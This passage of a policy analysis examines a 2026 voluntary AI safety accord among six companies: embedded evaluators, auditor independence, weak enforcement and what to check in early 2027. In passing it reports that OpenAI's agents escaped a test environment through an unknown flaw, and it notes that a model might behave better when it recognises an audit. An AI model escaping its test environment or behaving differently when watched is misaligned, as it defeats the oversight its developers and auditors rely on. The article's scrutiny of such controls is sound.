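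Board committees are further from the decision and meet too rarely to approve individual tests. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its board's safety committee could delay the release of a model, but the Hugging Face hack happened during a test, before any question of release arose. A formally independent committee can also have little power in practice. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes, so directors who defied him could lose their seats.

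### Assessors already inside two companies

Two of the six signatories have already shown that they can give auditors access, even though AI companies guard their models and research closely.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

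OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements go well beyond a questionnaire. Someone who works inside a company can learn that a team has skipped a check, a fact unlikely to appear in any document written for outsiders. The right to publish also matters because companies may pay for an audit and then keep the results to themselves, as New York's experience with hiring software showed.

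Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside large banks all year. The comparison fits METR's access but overstates its authority. Bank examiners work for a regulator that has a legal right to enter a bank and can order it to change its conduct, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and cannot order anything. The accord gives Anthropic and OpenAI a little more reason to keep their assessors, since a company that removed them would have to find another auditor or openly break its promise.

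The limits on publication will matter most when an assessor finds something embarrassing. A redaction can protect a trade secret or hide how serious a problem was, and readers cannot tell which. A two-month delay might mean a report on a dangerous model appears after its successor has come out. Both arrangements are too new to show how the companies will use these powers.

They also make the deadline for hiring an auditor a poor test of these two companies, which could meet it without doing anything new. The other four signatories would have to do more to meet it. Nvidia is a special case because it mainly makes chips, and it is unclear which of its models an auditor would examine.

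### Can anyone do the audit?

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examined four proposals for regulating AI in the United States, including auditing, and concluded that all four face the same practical problems: the government has to coordinate and enforce the rules, the scope has to stay manageable, and regulators need standards and measurements on which experts do not yet agree. The paper also warned that goals such as safety, privacy and accuracy can conflict, and that the conflicts become more obvious as a rule becomes more specific.

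The accord's strongest feature is its scope, which covers six companies and a short list of dangers. Because it applies to training as well as deployment, it addresses some risks that arise before a model's release, which the EU's AI Act may miss. Although someone coordinates the accord, no one is responsible for enforcing it.

The accord's measurement problem can be only partly solved at present. An auditor can test many controls directly. For example, if a company uses software to detect models that try to leave a test environment, the auditor could simulate 200 escape attempts. If the software catches all 200, it probably misses fewer than about 1.5% of similar attempts. This result is weak evidence about methods the auditor did not think of, and OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw. There is no comparable test for the promise to monitor alignment. Researchers disagree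 about how to measure whether a model shares its developer's aims, and a model might behave better when it recognises an audit.

An auditor can therefore feasibly assess controls but not certify that a model is safe. The official texts do not clearly separate these two jobs. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether controls work, but in the December statement companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". The public could easily mistake a favourable report on the controls for a guarantee that the model is safe.

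The institutional problem is that the companies choose their own auditors and presumably pay them. The best evidence on this arrangement comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

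The six AI companies could copy this by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors. They might benefit less than Gujarat did, because its plants faced a legal limit and a regulator. A nonprofit such as METR may also have less need to please a client than a commercial audit firm, since its influence depends on people believing its reports. If only a few organisations understand these models well enough to audit them, there will be few auditors to assign at random.

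An audit firm has objected that the accord does not define who may carry out an audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, one by admitting specialists for months and the other by buying a quick review of its documents.

The objection is right, but Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, so she has an interest in the remedy she proposes. She recommends minimum qualifications for auditors and, where appropriate, accreditation. Depending on how they were written, these requirements might favour established audit firms over small research groups that know more about how models behave. Desai acknowledges that auditors and technical evaluators have different skills and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. Her suggestion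 that auditors should not review controls they helped design is sensible regardless of who benefits.

### More than in 2023?

There are good reasons to expect the companies to do more than they did after the 2023 commitments, when they published evidence for only about half of what they had promised. The new commitments have dates, and most are specific enough for an observer to tell whether a company has met them. It is easier to check whether a company has an external auditor on 1 January than whether it is "protecting children", which could mean almost anything. There are also only six signatories, so a journalist can ask each of them. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), wrote that the December meeting "adds heft" to the accord.

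The companies also face more public pressure. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September poll in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. The decision was unrelated to the accord, but it shows that at least one signatory will sometimes delay a release.

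The strongest reason for doubt is that the threat of federal regulation is weaker than in 2023, when the White House at least presented its commitments as a first step towards binding rules. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety, and on the day of the signing he promised that the government would not limit the technology's development. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that technological change had made earlier legislative proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". The accord mentions possible future laws, but companies have little reason to fear them soon.

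Other authorities can apply some of the missing pressure. California can sue a large developer that does not follow its own safety framework. The FTC can act if a company deceives customers about its audits, and its chairman helps lead the task force. But these powers depend on what companies have published or told their customers. A company that hires an auditor, keeps the report private and makes no claims about it would be hard to challenge this way.

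The task force's independence from the companies is also uncertain. The Straits Times reports that Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. If the task force praises OpenAI's compliance without publishing evidence, the donations give rivals and the public a reason to doubt the task force. They do not prove that officials will favour OpenAI, which the FTC has subpoenaed.

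Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, argues more broadly in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The December deadlines do not solve this problem, because they do not specify what the standards must contain. A standard for controls could be as lenient as xAI's old limit on dishonesty and still meet the January deadline.

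The dates make it likely that most companies will take the listed steps. The greater risk is decoupling, in which a company has the team, the auditor and the committee, but the people running tests work as they did before. Outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had acted on the 2023 commitments, whereas under this accord they may know that it acted but not whether anything changed as a result.

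### What to check in early 2027

Six companies each made five commitments, which gives an observer 30 items to check, 18 of them from 1 January. However, the companies only have to announce their roadmaps. A company could form its team and hire its auditor without telling the public, so silence would again be weak evidence that it had broken its promise. The task force could solve this by publishing a list of what each company has done. Since the accord has no penalties, the main sanction available to the task force is naming the companies that missed a deadline.

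When a company names its auditor, the terms of the audit will be more informative than the name. They should show who pays the auditor, whether it can publish without permission, how much the company can redact, and whether the audit covers internal tests as well as released models. An auditor that sees only the documents the company provides will probably miss the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face hack.

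The control standards are due at the end of January. A useful standard sets a condition that a company could fail to meet, such as keeping a model off the internet until two people have checked its test environment. Violations of a vague promise to use "appropriate safeguards" would be much harder to identify. Observers can also ask whether each board committee met, whether its members had seen anything from the auditor, and whether they told the company to change anything.

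Better evidence that the accord had worked would take longer to appear. An auditor might publish a finding that its client disliked, or a company might postpone a test because somebody had found a flaw in the test environment. Even one such postponement would be stronger evidence than six announcements that the companies had hired auditors.
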